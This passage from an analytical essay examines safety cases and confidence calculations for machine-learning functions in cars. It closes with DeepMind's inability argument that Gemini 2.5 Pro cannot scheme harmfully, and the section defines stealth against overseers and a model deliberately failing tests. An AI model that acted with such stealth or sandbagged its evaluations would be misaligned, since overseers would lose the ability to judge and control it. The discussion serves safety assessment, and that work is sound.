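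Bloomfield and Rushby accept an argument only if it is logically sound and every defeater has been either defeated or accepted as a negligible risk. They also require the conclusion to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment. An indefeasible conclusion is still not certain, because sensors will fail at random and some evidence may be less conclusive than it looks.

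The requirement is very hard to meet for a learned function. If nobody can list what makes a pedestrian difficult to detect, it is credible that somebody will discover a new difficulty next month. One response is to allow for such discoveries in the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that a claim in Assurance 2.0 can contain a probability. A team could claim that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 500, including misses from causes nobody has listed. A single new cause would then not overturn the conclusion if the allowance for unlisted causes was large enough. But the team would need evidence for the size of the allowance, and a discovery much worse than expected would still change the assessment.

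Assurance 2.0 also separates two claims that a team makes from evidence. The *measured claim* records what the team observed, for example that the detector found 2,820 of 3,000 pedestrians in the test images. The *useful claim* is what the team wants to conclude, such as that the detector finds at least 93% of pedestrians on the road. A *sideclaim* states what must be true to justify inferring the second claim from the first, for example that the labels are accurate and the images representative. Few people would dispute the measured claim, so most doubts about validity are doubts about the sideclaim.

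To judge whether a piece of evidence is worth having, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest comparing how likely it would be if the useful claim were true and if it were false. One measure they mention is:

log [P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C)]

Here C is the useful claim and E is the measured one. Suppose 90% of safe detectors and 90% of dangerous ones would reach a certain level of neuron coverage. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the result should not change anybody's confidence. If 90% of safe detectors but only 10% of dangerous ones would pass a certain road test, the ratio is 9, and a pass would raise an assessor's confidence from 50% to 90%. Nobody has measured these percentages for real detectors, but it is still useful to ask a team how often a dangerous detector would have produced the same result.

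### Three ways of calculating confidence

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that a defeater in a purely qualitative argument either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. Most doubts about a dataset weaken a claim without refuting it. For example, an assessor who learns that nobody checked a fifth of the labels will trust the result less but not dismiss it. Several groups of researchers have tried to express this partial loss of trust in numbers.

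*Bayesian networks* give each claim a probability of being true and calculate a parent claim's probability from those of its sub-claims. Diemert and Weber describe a version by Hobbs and Lloyd. For each step, the user chooses whether the parent needs all of its sub-claims or only one. The user also states how much the parent's probability would fall if a particular sub-claim were false, and how much doubt about the parent would remain even if all the sub-claims were true.

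Suppose a parent claim needs two sub-claims. An assessor is 90% confident that the test data are adequate and 95% confident that the detector met its target on them. Inadequate data would reduce belief in the parent by 80%, and a missed target would reduce it to zero. A further 5% doubt remains in any case. If the doubts are independent, belief in the parent is:

0.95 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.10) × (1 − 1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

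If confidence in the data falls from 90% to 60%, the result falls to 0.61. The calculation shows exactly how doubt about the data weakens the claim, but the assessor had to supply five numbers for a single step.

A single probability can also hide the difference between mixed evidence and no evidence. Someone who has examined a dataset and found as many reasons to trust it as to distrust it might say 50%, and so might someone who has never seen it. *Dempster–Shafer theory* distinguishes these cases by letting an assessor leave part of the judgement open. For example, an assessor might assign 0.6 to "the labels are accurate" and 0.1 to "they are not", and leave 0.3 uncommitted. Belief in the claim is then 0.6. Its plausibility, which is what belief would be if the uncommitted 0.3 were all assigned to the claim, is 0.9. In the version that Diemert and Weber examined, users replace decimals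 with two five-point scales, one for how acceptable a claim is and one for how sure they are.

*Subjective logic*, developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, expresses the same idea with three numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. These numbers form an opinion when combined with a base rate, the probability someone would assume without any evidence. Subjective logic also has a rule for turning counts into opinions, which makes it attractive for test results.

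### An opinion about traffic cones

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues apply subjective logic to a learned function that helps a car recognise motorway construction sites by detecting traffic cones. Their main interest is in updating confidence while the car drives, but they start from an ordinary test in which the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With r successes, s failures and the usual constant of 2, the opinion is:

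belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2) = 2,334 ÷ 2,442 ≈ 0.956

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2) = 106 ÷ 2,442 ≈ 0.043

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2) = 2 ÷ 2,442 ≈ 0.001

The uncertainty is tiny because it reflects only the sample size. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues add further uncertainty because too little may be known about the dataset's quality, but they don't state how much they add or how they chose the amount.

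A standard way to do this is trust discounting, which is outside the paper's scope. An assessor chooses a degree of trust in the dataset, multiplies belief and disbelief by it, and assigns the rest to uncertainty. With trust of 0.8, belief falls to about 0.765 and uncertainty rises to about 0.20. The last column below gives the number of cones that would have produced the same opinion without a discount, if the same proportion had been found.

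| Trust in the dataset | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Equivalent number of cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 2,440 |
| 0.95 | 0.908 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 0.860 | 0.039 | 0.101 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 0.765 | 0.035 | 0.201 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.573 | 0.026 | 0.400 | 3 |

With trust of 0.8, an opinion based on 2,440 cones is no firmer than one based on eight. If the team tested ten times as many cones from the same source and found the same share, belief would stay at 0.765. This is sensible up to a point, but it makes the result depend almost entirely on the 0.8, which did not come from the test.

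If a team re-checks a sample of images and finds correct labels in 80% of them, it doesn't follow that the dataset deserves trust of 0.8, because errors in a fifth of the images might change the measured recall by a tenth of a percentage point or by ten points. A record of how often similar results from earlier datasets held up on the road would be a better basis for a trust value, but hardly any such record exists for learned functions. That leaves expert judgement, and nobody can calibrate the experts without knowing how much trust past datasets deserved.

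The discount is also crude, because it treats the dataset as if there were an 80% chance that it is entirely reliable and a 20% chance that it is uninformative. Most flawed datasets are still quite informative. Suppose the team's actual worry is that the labels omit 2% of the cones, or about 50. The detector's recall would be 93.7% if it missed all 50 and 95.7% if it found them all. This specific doubt changes recall by no more than about two points, whereas the general discount removed a fifth of the belief. Engineers should therefore work out the effect of a doubt directly wherever they can, and use discounts only for doubts they can't describe more precisely.

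If nobody has checked the labels, the lost belief should move to uncertainty. If somebody has checked them and found that the detector missed many cones that the labels omitted, this is evidence *against* the claim, and the belief should move to disbelief. Moving a fifth of the belief to disbelief would again leave belief at 0.765, but disbelief would be 0.23 and uncertainty almost zero. An assessor who saw only the belief couldn't tell whether the team needs to check its data or improve its detector.

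### Recall is not confidence in a claim

A more basic problem with the cone calculation is that it doesn't show how confident anyone should be that a typical safety claim is true. The 2,334 successes are cones that the detector found, so a belief of 0.956 describes how likely it is to find the next cone. A safety claim is normally a statement that is either true or false, such as "recall is at least 95%".

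The two can be very far apart. If the dataset is sound, the cones are independent tests, and every recall was equally likely before the test, the same data give these results:

| Target for recall | Probability that the detector meets it |
|---|---|
| 94% | more than 99.9% |
| 95% | about 93% |
| 96% | about 18% |
| 99% | practically zero |

A detector that just met the 99% target would miss about 24 of the 2,440 cones, but this one missed 106. The test is therefore overwhelming evidence against a claim of 99% recall. Yet the formula doesn't include the target, so it gives a belief of 0.956 whatever the target is. Anyone who attached this opinion to the claim "recall is at least 99%" would be treating a clear failure as strong support. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues attach it to a broader claim about the model's performance, which hides the problem because that claim has no threshold.

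Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between probabilities that are part of a claim, such as a limit on how often a system may fail, and probabilities that express an assessor's confidence that a claim is true. The 95% target is the first kind, and the 93% in the table is the second. A safety case for a learned function usually needs both, and they are easy to confuse because both are percentages and may have similar values.

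The target also affects how to account for doubt about the dataset. In Assurance 2.0, confidence in the useful claim is the probability that it is true given the measurement, multiplied by confidence in the sideclaim, which here is that the dataset is sound. With a 95% target, the probability is 0.93, so 80% confidence in the dataset gives 0.93 × 0.8, or about 0.74. This is cautious because it ignores the chance that recall meets the target even if the dataset is flawed. The 0.8 is still a judgement, but the result is at least about the claim that somebody will rely on.

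### From several sub-claims to one conclusion

Once an assessor has a number for every sub-claim, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If the top claim needs five independent sub-claims and the assessor is 95% confident in each, the confidence that all five are true is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Small doubts about five pieces of evidence add up to considerable doubt about the conclusion, even though nobody has found anything wrong. The effect is much greater in larger arguments. The six published arguments that Diemert and Weber used contain 110 pieces of evidence on average. With 99% confidence in each of 110 pieces, the product of those confidences is only 0.33.

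The inferences from evidence to claims also reduce confidence. Herd and colleagues work through a small argument using subjective logic, giving each step of support a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim reaches only 0.86. When belief in three pieces of evidence drops to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, belief in the top claim falls to 0.74. The 0.6 lowers the result less than it otherwise would because it applies to one of two alternatives, and the claim above needs only one of them to hold.

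Multiplication is correct only if the doubts are independent. Herd and colleagues concede that they often aren't, for example when several metrics come from the same dataset or model. Suppose the only serious doubt about the five sub-claims is a 5% chance that their shared dataset is unrepresentative. Confidence in the conclusion is then 0.95, because the same doubt affects all five. If instead each sub-claim had its own 5% chance of being false, and no two could be false together, confidence would be 0.75. Without knowing how the doubts are related, an assessor can say only that confidence lies between 0.75 and 0.95.

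When several claims must all be true, multiplying the confidence in each usually gives too low a result if the claims rest on shared data. Shared data are more dangerous when a team offers two pieces of evidence for the *same* claim, because they can make confidence too high. Suppose each piece has a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, both pieces are misleading only 1% of the time, which seems to justify 99% confidence. But if both come from the same dataset, and the doubt is whether that dataset is representative, they will mislead together and confidence should be about 90%. Counting the dataset twice makes the remaining doubt look ten times smaller than it is. Subjective logic has a separate rule for dependent evidence, which averages opinions instead of accumulating them, but somebody has to notice the dependence before choosing that rule.

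Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying the confidences in the pieces of evidence or, more cautiously, adding up the doubts. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a presentation from a project that built tools for Assurance 2.0, describes the doubt about the conclusion as normally the sum of the doubts about all the evidence. With 110 pieces of evidence and 1% doubt about each, the doubts add up to 110%, so this rule can't guarantee any confidence in the conclusion. By 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use, because the resulting confidence was always very low and hardly depended on how the argument was built.

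In their new method, the rule depends on why a claim has several sub-claims. Two sub-claims may cover different circumstances, such as day and night, or they may support the same conclusion in different ways, as testing and static analysis do for ordinary software. When they support the same conclusion, confidence in it can be higher than confidence in either sub-claim, because one removes doubts that the other leaves. This clearly improves on treating every argument as a list of things that could be false. But the assessor must judge how far the doubts overlap, which is especially hard when the evidence all comes from one set of images.

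### Counterexamples and replies

A formula can follow the rules of probability and still be a bad guide to whether a system should go into service. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016; journal version 2017) looked for evidence that such formulas work.

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a closely related method, such as subjective opinions, and one used weighted averages. Most proposals included a single worked example with a plausible result, and only two included any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example and then to find a similar argument for which the technique gave an implausible answer. Where possible, they kept the original rules and similar weights to avoid the objection that they had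 misused the technique.

They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve, but none for the other three, which include Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian networks. An invented example shows how a formula can go wrong. Suppose a system has ten hazards, and an assessor is 99% confident that the team has controlled each of nine but only 10% confident about the tenth. Averaging these figures gives about 90%, even though the system probably has an uncontrolled hazard. Multiplying them gives about 9%, which reflects the problem, but multiplication would also give low figures for many long arguments that have no such flaw.

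Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for fielding a critical system. A counterexample shows that a technique can't be trusted in every case, but not that it is worse than an experienced assessor working without it. Graydon and Holloway accept that somebody might claim a technique is better on average, but reply that only controlled experiments or historical studies could establish this. Calling a result implausible also takes judgement, since nobody knows the true confidence in an argument, though few engineers would disagree in a case like the tenth hazard.

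Bloomfield and Rushby claim that their 2025 method is not susceptible to the counterexamples. One difference is that Assurance 2.0 requires an argument to be logically sound and to survive the search for defeaters before anyone calculates anything, whereas many other methods rely heavily on the numbers to judge the argument. The uncontrolled tenth hazard should therefore stop the argument before averaging can hide it. This is a good answer to the known counterexamples, but a method can avoid all of them and still give bad advice. Finding out whether this one does would take the experiments Graydon and Holloway asked for.

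Bloomfield and Rushby also defend numbers in principle, because words can mislead too. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that numbers have done harm as well. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, engineers had serious concerns about how its seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. The two cases suggest asking for a number together with the reasons for it, and distrusting a number that nobody can explain.

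A more practical objection is the work involved. Graydon and Holloway complained that nobody had shown that the techniques could work on arguments of realistic size, and Diemert and Weber's 2026 study was apparently the first to address this. For an argument with about 350 elements, their model predicts 14 hours for the Bayesian method, 26 for the Dempster–Shafer method and 13 for Certus, their own method, in which assessors choose from verbal levels of belief. These averages assume that software fills in four-fifths of the steps with default settings. Specifying every step in full would take Certus users 270 hours.

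Even 26 hours would be a short time to spend on a document that can take years to write. But Diemert and Weber chose the timings by intuition, allowing five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence and half a minute for each decision about how belief passes upwards. Five minutes may be enough to confirm that somebody approved a document, but it isn't enough to decide whether a set of street images represents a city. If each of the 132 pieces of evidence in the model took an hour, the Bayesian method would need about 135 hours. Default settings also have a drawback, because a default weight acts as a judgement about the argument even though nobody has made that judgement.

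### Comparing parts of an argument

Numbers are easier to defend for comparing parts of an argument than for deciding whether to accept the whole. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures* takes this position and uses its figures to help assessors keep track of the strong and weak parts, not to make the overall decision.

Suppose an argument for a detector depends on five independent sub-claims. The assessor is 95% confident in four of them and 80% confident in the fifth, which is that the test data represent the roads where the car will drive. Multiplying these gives 65% confidence that all five are true. Raising confidence in the fifth to 95% would lift that to 77%, about as much as raising confidence in each of the other four to 99%.

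The assessor can learn from this calculation without believing that the true confidence is 0.65. The data would still be the best place to start if the 80% were really 70% or 85%. But if the assessor had initially put it at 95%, the calculation would not have drawn attention to the data.

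## When a convincing case can be made without agreed methods

Doubts about data, metrics and assessors lead many engineers to a general argument about learned functions:

1. Evidence supports a safety claim only if there is a reason to think that this kind of evidence is enough.
2. For learned functions, no such reason is generally accepted.
3. Expert judgement and the reasoning in standards take its place.
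4. Their authority comes from experience, and there is little experience with learned functions.

If all four premises hold, a safety case for a learned function deserves less confidence than its orderly structure suggests. An approved safety case is then weaker evidence that the function is safe, though this doesn't make the function unsafe.

### Agreement and knowledge

The first premise is right, but the reason can be specific to one function and doesn't have to be a general rule about a kind of evidence. For example, if a computer has compared a network with the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables for every combination of inputs, people can accept that the two match without an industry consensus on neural networks.

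The second premise is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody has found a good reason, or that somebody has and others haven't accepted it yet. A team may understand its AI function well enough to give a sound argument before anyone outside the company has read it. People can also agree on a poor measure. If every car maker decided that 98% neuron coverage was enough, assessors would stop disputing the figure, but detectors would miss as many pedestrians as before.

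For complex perception functions, engineers lack knowledge as well as agreed methods. Burton criticises the machine-learning community's metrics and observes that safety engineers have described processes and argument structures without giving detailed criteria for the evidence. Burton wants engineers to trace how a cause, such as a gap in the training data, produces a weakness in the model, then a wrong output, and finally a dangerous failure of the system. Anyone who understood that chain for pedestrian detection could say which tests would expose the failures that matter. Without that understanding, agreeing on a list of tests would settle the debate too early.

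Agreement has some value of its own. If a standard fixes the method in advance, a developer can't try five methods and report only the best result. Agreement is also evidence that a method works if people reached it by checking one another's results, but it is much weaker evidence if a committee reached it by compromise.

The third and fourth premises are true of some functions and not others. A reason can also come from physics. If an engineer can explain why a wet road sounds different from a dry one, any acoustics expert can check that reason, whether or not a standard mentions it. Experience is limited for rare misses by a camera network, but not for every function that uses machine learning.

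The argument is therefore strong against a pedestrian detector and weaker against functions that engineers understand well. In both cases, its strength depends mostly on how much people know about the function, and the lack of agreement largely results from gaps in that knowledge.

### A car that listens to the road

The best counterexample is *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2021), from a team at Fraunhofer and the car maker Porsche. It presents a safety argument for a learned function that detects whether the road is dry from tyre noise. Microphones in the wheel housings record the noise, and a classifier labels the road as dry or not. The car then adapts its chassis and powertrain control to the expected grip.

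In earlier versions, limits elsewhere in the car kept a wrong answer from the classifier from doing much harm, so ordinary quality management was enough. Relaxing those limits would make the function more useful but also more dangerous, so the classifier now had to meet a requirement at integrity level B of ISO 26262 that it must not report "dry" when the road is not dry.

The only error that matters for safety is reporting "dry" on a road that isn't dry. If the classifier reports "not dry" on a dry road, the car is more cautious than it needs to be. The team could therefore have the system report "not dry" whenever there was doubt. It combines readings from several microphones over several time steps before it reports "dry", and it chooses "not dry" if they conflict.

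The team next listed what affects the sound: the tyres, the road surface and the medium the sound travels through. It divided these into properties such as rubber mixture, tyre pressure and tyre size. There were far too many combinations to test. Ten properties with five values each, for example, would give almost ten million. The engineers reduced the number by judging how each property affects the sound. For tyre size, they tested only the smallest and largest, and they left out combinations of properties if they could find no joint effect.

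Testing the two extremes of ten properties one at a time takes only 20 tests, but this relies on the judgement that the properties don't interact. If worn tyres and low pressure together made a wet road sound dry, though neither did so alone, the 20 tests would miss it. With such combinations included, the input space wasn't small, but engineers knew what it consisted of, so they could look for physically plausible interactions.

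The classifier is unusually easy to inspect. Training reduces the recordings to a set of features and produces prototypes, which are typical examples of dry and non-dry sounds. In use, the classifier answers "dry" if the distance between the current sound and the dry prototype is below a threshold, and "not dry" otherwise. A learned formula also shifts the prototype to suit the current situation.

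Experts could check whether the prototypes matched what they knew about the sound of dry and wet roads. Small disturbances also have small effects. If noise moves a sound's features by 0.1, its distance from a fixed prototype changes by at most 0.1, so only sounds already close to the threshold can change class. Burton and colleagues found no region where slightly changing the features drastically changed the output, and this let them do far fewer field tests.

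They still tested the function in simulation with added noise, on test tracks and on public roads. When a field result didn't fit their list of influences, they revised the list.

| Feature of the tyre-noise function | What it contributed to the argument | The pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is always safe | Doubtful sounds count as "not dry" | Braking whenever in doubt causes ghost braking |
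| Engineers can list the main influences | Tests follow from the physics of the sound | Nobody can list everything that makes a person hard to see |
| Experts can read the model | They can compare prototypes with known sounds | No weight corresponds to a feature of a pedestrian |
| Small changes have small effects | Results extend to similar sounds | Small changes to an image can change the output |
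| An earlier version had less influence on the car | Engineers already knew some difficult conditions | A first version has no such history |

The team judged its own case to be convincing, and it recommends an independent evaluation by a qualified third party. The paper gives no error rate and does not settle how detailed the list of influences has to be, what statistical performance to demand or when to stop testing. The classifier performs poorly on completely new road surfaces, and shifting the dry prototype sometimes moves it towards the sounds of non-dry roads, which makes the dangerous error more likely.

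So the team still lacked agreed methods, but its disputes were narrower. An assessor who suspects that worn tyres and low pressure interact can ask for that test and get an answer within days, but one who suspects that a street-image dataset lacks some unknown kind of pedestrian can't ask for anything so specific.

Burton and Herd reached a similar general view in 2023. They think a convincing argument may eventually be possible if the environment and task are uncertain but engineers understand the model very well. It might also be possible for an opaque network with a simple, well-defined task, such as the ACAS Xu networks. If the environment, task and model are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies". This is a judgement, with no measured boundary between the cases, and it concerns arguments based mainly on understanding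 the environment, task and model. A fleet's crash record can support a claim about a whole vehicle without anyone understanding its networks, although that takes a great many miles.

### Narrowing the task and the conditions

Developers of a complex function can try to give it some of the features that helped with the tyre noise. For instance, if the car is required to detect every obstacle, nobody has to define a pedestrian.

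For the new requirement, the team needs evidence that the detector finds objects of every shape above a stated size, including kinds it has never been trained on, and that it seldom reacts to harmless ones. If a car passes 1,000 leaves, bags, puddles and manhole covers an hour, one false alarm per 10,000 of them will make it brake needlessly about once every ten hours. Some function still has to do the old task of telling a child from a post if the car is to slow down for a child at the kerb who may run into the road.

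A new task also doesn't remove failures caused by the sensor. Glare can hide an unclassified obstacle from a camera as easily as it hides a pedestrian. A laser scanner measures distance directly, without having to recognise anything, but dark cloth reflects little laser light, so a black coat may be hard for both the camera and the scanner to detect.

Restricting the operating conditions requires limits that a car can check. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives such limits for the obstacle detector in an automated valet-parking system. It starts from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, traces the conditions that contribute to it, and divides each condition into measurable classes. The worst class of fog, for example, has a visibility below 60 metres.

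They also refine the limits by learning if-then rules from simulated runs, but someone has to check those rules. One rule covers driving faster than about 57 km/h in heavy rain. If its fog value means visibility in metres, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the rule permits driving when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and forbids it in clearer air. That makes no physical sense and probably reflects quirks of the simulated runs. An engineer can at least see the mistake, which would be much harder if a neural network had learned the limits.

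The safety case then needs evidence that the limits exclude the conditions in which the detector fails, that the car can detect when it is about to cross a limit, and that it can then stop safely. If the car measures visibility with the same camera it uses to detect people, a dirty lens may make both functions fail at once. A separate light or rain sensor avoids that problem, but engineers still can't set limits to exclude conditions that nobody has identified.

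Burton and Herd suggest starting with tight restrictions and loosening them as observations from operation reduce the uncertainty. Each step needs a revised safety argument, because evidence collected at 30 km/h in car parks is of little use for judging safety on a main road at dusk.

### Monitors and redundant sensors

A second way of detecting a person can compensate for the network's misses. Burton measures this with diagnostic coverage, the share of the model's errors that the additional measure catches. Coverage has to be high enough for each class of error separately, because an overall figure can be misleading. In the following invented example, a radar checks a camera detector that misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians.

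| Cause of the miss | Missed by the camera | Caught by the radar | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Partly hidden by parked cars | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Total | 100 | 67 | 67% |

On streets where glare causes only 20 of the 100 misses and parked cars cause 80, the radar would catch 39. The number of pedestrians that both sensors miss would rise from 33 to 61, even though neither sensor had become worse.

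Checks also work better against false alarms than against misses, because a missed pedestrian leaves no report to check. Burton concludes that developers can accept more false alarms from the network in exchange for fewer misses, provided a later filter removes most of the false alarms. If there is no effective check for misses, the network has to meet a stricter limit.

Shared causes of failure can remove most of the benefit of redundancy. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also defeats the radar, both sensors miss the same pedestrian about 11 times in a million. If their misses were independent, this would happen about once in a million.

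To show with 95% confidence that this share is no more than 1%, a team needs about 300 pedestrians whom the camera missed, and the radar must have found all of them. If the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000, that takes about 300,000 encounters, as many as it would take to show directly that the pair misses fewer than one in 100,000. The team needs fewer encounters if it provokes misses with glare or dark clothing, but then it tests only the causes it has thought of.

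The software that combines the sensors also matters. A car that brakes when either sensor detects a person will miss fewer people, but brake unnecessarily more often, than one that brakes only when both do. Both sensors may also depend on the same clock, power supply or tracking program, so evidence that the sensors themselves are different is not enough to show that they fail independently.

### Evidence that can fail for different reasons

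Burton sorts the evidence for a learned function into four kinds: direct measurements of the failure rate, tests of particular weaknesses, evidence about checks during operation, and evidence for design choices such as the training data. One kind is usually not enough on its own, but each can support assumptions behind the others. For instance, a count of misses relies on the test images including the difficult cases, and an analysis of what causes misses can show which cases those are. Burton, Hellert and colleagues also combine methods to estimate a model's performance and reduce the effect of its weaknesses.

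Without agreed methods, a convincing safety case depends on having pieces of evidence that could be wrong for different reasons. For example, road footage has missing labels, and encounters on a test track are staged. If a detector does well on both, neither flaw can explain both results. Three datasets from the same camera car and labelling company would add much less, because they could share the same flaws.

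A team can check whether its evidence is diverse by taking one doubt at a time, such as "our data contain no wheelchair users", and removing all the evidence that depends on the doubtful data. If nothing is left to support the claim, the evidence was less diverse than it looked. The team needs records of what produced each result, including the images, labels, simulator and software. The check fails if everyone shares a mistake, such as a definition of a pedestrian that leaves out a man lying in the road, because nobody will raise the doubt.

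### Updating the argument in operation

The remaining remedy is to keep testing the argument after release. The standard UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, a team might claim that its detector finds pedestrians before the car has to brake for them. The indicator could be the share of pedestrians first detected within braking distance, with a threshold of one in 1,000. If the share exceeds that, the claim has failed and the team has to respond.

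Lagging indicators count outcomes, such as accidents or driver interventions. Leading indicators are meant to give earlier warning, for example when the detector becomes less certain about what it detects.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use a leading indicator to update a number for confidence automatically. Starting from their cone detector's test results, they run it in a simulator and examine ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Each group of ten frames, called a window, produces an opinion made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which updates the opinion about the claim:

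ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

Here ω is the current opinion about the claim, ω_SPI is the opinion from the latest window, and ω′ is the result. The symbol ⊕ adds the new evidence to the old. The symbol ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, so that evidence of violations becomes a challenge to the claim, and ⊠ applies that challenge by moving some of the belief in the claim to disbelief.

The table shows the effect on a claim that starts with 88 successes and 10 failures, assuming the challenge moves belief in proportion to the window's disbelief. That disbelief is one-sixth when two of the ten frames are violations.

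| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.880 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| After a window without violations | 0.891 | 0.091 | 0.018 |
| After a window with two violations, adding evidence only | 0.873 | 0.109 | 0.018 |
| After the same window, with the challenge | 0.727 | 0.255 | 0.018 |

The two violations would have little effect under ordinary counting. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues add the extra penalty so that a violation lowers confidence immediately and good performance restores it slowly, and they acknowledge that this departs from Bayesian statistics. In their simulation, belief fell when the detector misjudged several cones, probably because some cones hid others, and then recovered gradually.

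In the example above, belief returns to 0.88 after 14 windows without violations, which takes 14 seconds at ten frames a second. The method assumes that the windows are independent, but if a car follows the same row of cones for those 14 seconds, the 140 frames are not separate tests.

The published procedure also counts a frame without any cones as a success. An hour on a motorway without roadworks would therefore raise belief above 0.999, even though the detector had found nothing. Skipping empty frames would fix this. Until someone fixes both problems, the belief value is more useful as an alarm than as a measure of confidence. A fleet operator could, for example, restrict the cars' operation when belief stays low for a set time.

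Outside a simulator, the car has no count of the cones it missed, though it can sometimes detect a miss afterwards. If it first detects a pedestrian ten metres away on an open road, it probably missed the same person at 30 metres. But if it never detects somebody, it has no record of the miss unless another sensor or a collision reveals it.

This strengthens the common objection that monitoring produces evidence only once people are exposed to the system, including pedestrians who have not agreed to take part. Burton and Herd accept that some claims, such as the claim that the specification has no unknown gaps, may rest on qualitative arguments during development and gain indirect support from accident rates later. Testing those claims therefore depends partly on exposing people on the road to the system.

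Leading indicators reduce the harm if they warn of the same failures that cause collisions. Suppose there are 100 late detections for every collision. If the operator stops the fleet to investigate after ten late detections, there is about a 90% chance that it will stop the fleet before the first collision. If the collisions involve people whom the cars never detect at all, the late detections give no warning.

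A better reply is shadow mode, in which the detector runs while a person drives and its output controls nothing. This suits perception because the images hardly depend on who is driving. If somebody steps into the road every 10,000 kilometres, showing that the detector misses fewer than one in 500 takes about 1,500 such encounters without a miss, or 15 million kilometres. A thousand customers' cars could cover that in a year, and the team could replay the recordings through each new version of the network, as long as it kept them out of the training data. Somebody would still have to find and label the encounters, including those the driver didn't notice.

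Shadow mode can't show what happens when the car acts on its detections or when a driver starts to rely on it. Finding out takes a trial on real roads, which the maker can keep small. Over 100,000 kilometres, a system that just meets a limit of one collision per 50 million kilometres has a 0.2% chance of causing a collision. If the safety case is wrong and the system is 100 times worse, the chance is about 18%.

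## General-purpose models as a hard case

Engineers can narrow a function's task, add sensors and run small trials only if they know what the function is for. Large general-purpose models, such as Google's Gemini, have no fixed task. A developer trains one on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then finds out what it can do. The same model can summarise a contract, write software or work as an *agent*, carrying out a series of steps on a computer by itself.

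Developers have begun to write safety cases for general-purpose models partly because several parties need to check the same decision and no specification exists to check it against. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a shared document that developers use to show how they dealt with risks, regulators use to check compliance before approval, and auditors use to follow the system from version to version. But traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and Lee and colleagues point out that general-purpose models have none of these. Developers discover the models' abilities only after training, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control when that model changes.

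### The argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that deals with *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. It is hard to show that a model has no such goals. DeepMind therefore argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it had them, which is called an inability argument. A team of outside reviewers set out its structure in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*:

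1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
3. So it could not cause severe harm.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness includes knowing about language models and the setting the model runs in, using that knowledge to get things done, and looking for more of it.

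The conclusion follows from the premises, but how much the "or" strengthens the argument depends on whether the doubts about stealth and situational awareness are independent. If they are, an assessor who is 80% confident that the model lacks each ability can be 96% confident that it lacks at least one. If both doubts have the same cause, such as a model that fails tests on purpose, confidence stays at 80%. The reviewers recommended requiring the absence of both abilities.

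DeepMind gave little evidence for the first premise. It labelled part of that evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. They offered two counterexamples in which nobody needed stealth. In 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike cost the UK economy an estimated $2 billion or more, and in 2012, a faulty software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the $1 billion threshold for severe harm, which the reviewers set themselves because DeepMind's safety case had not defined the term. The CrowdStrike outage refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but it was an accident, so it provides little evidence about whether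 deliberate sabotage requires stealth.

For the second premise, DeepMind relied on behavioural evaluations, in which testers give the model a task and record what it does. Five tested stealth and eleven tested situational awareness.

### The external review

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on DeepMind's case for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop, so in some of their objections they are judging the case by a reviewer's own method. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers report no other response from the company.

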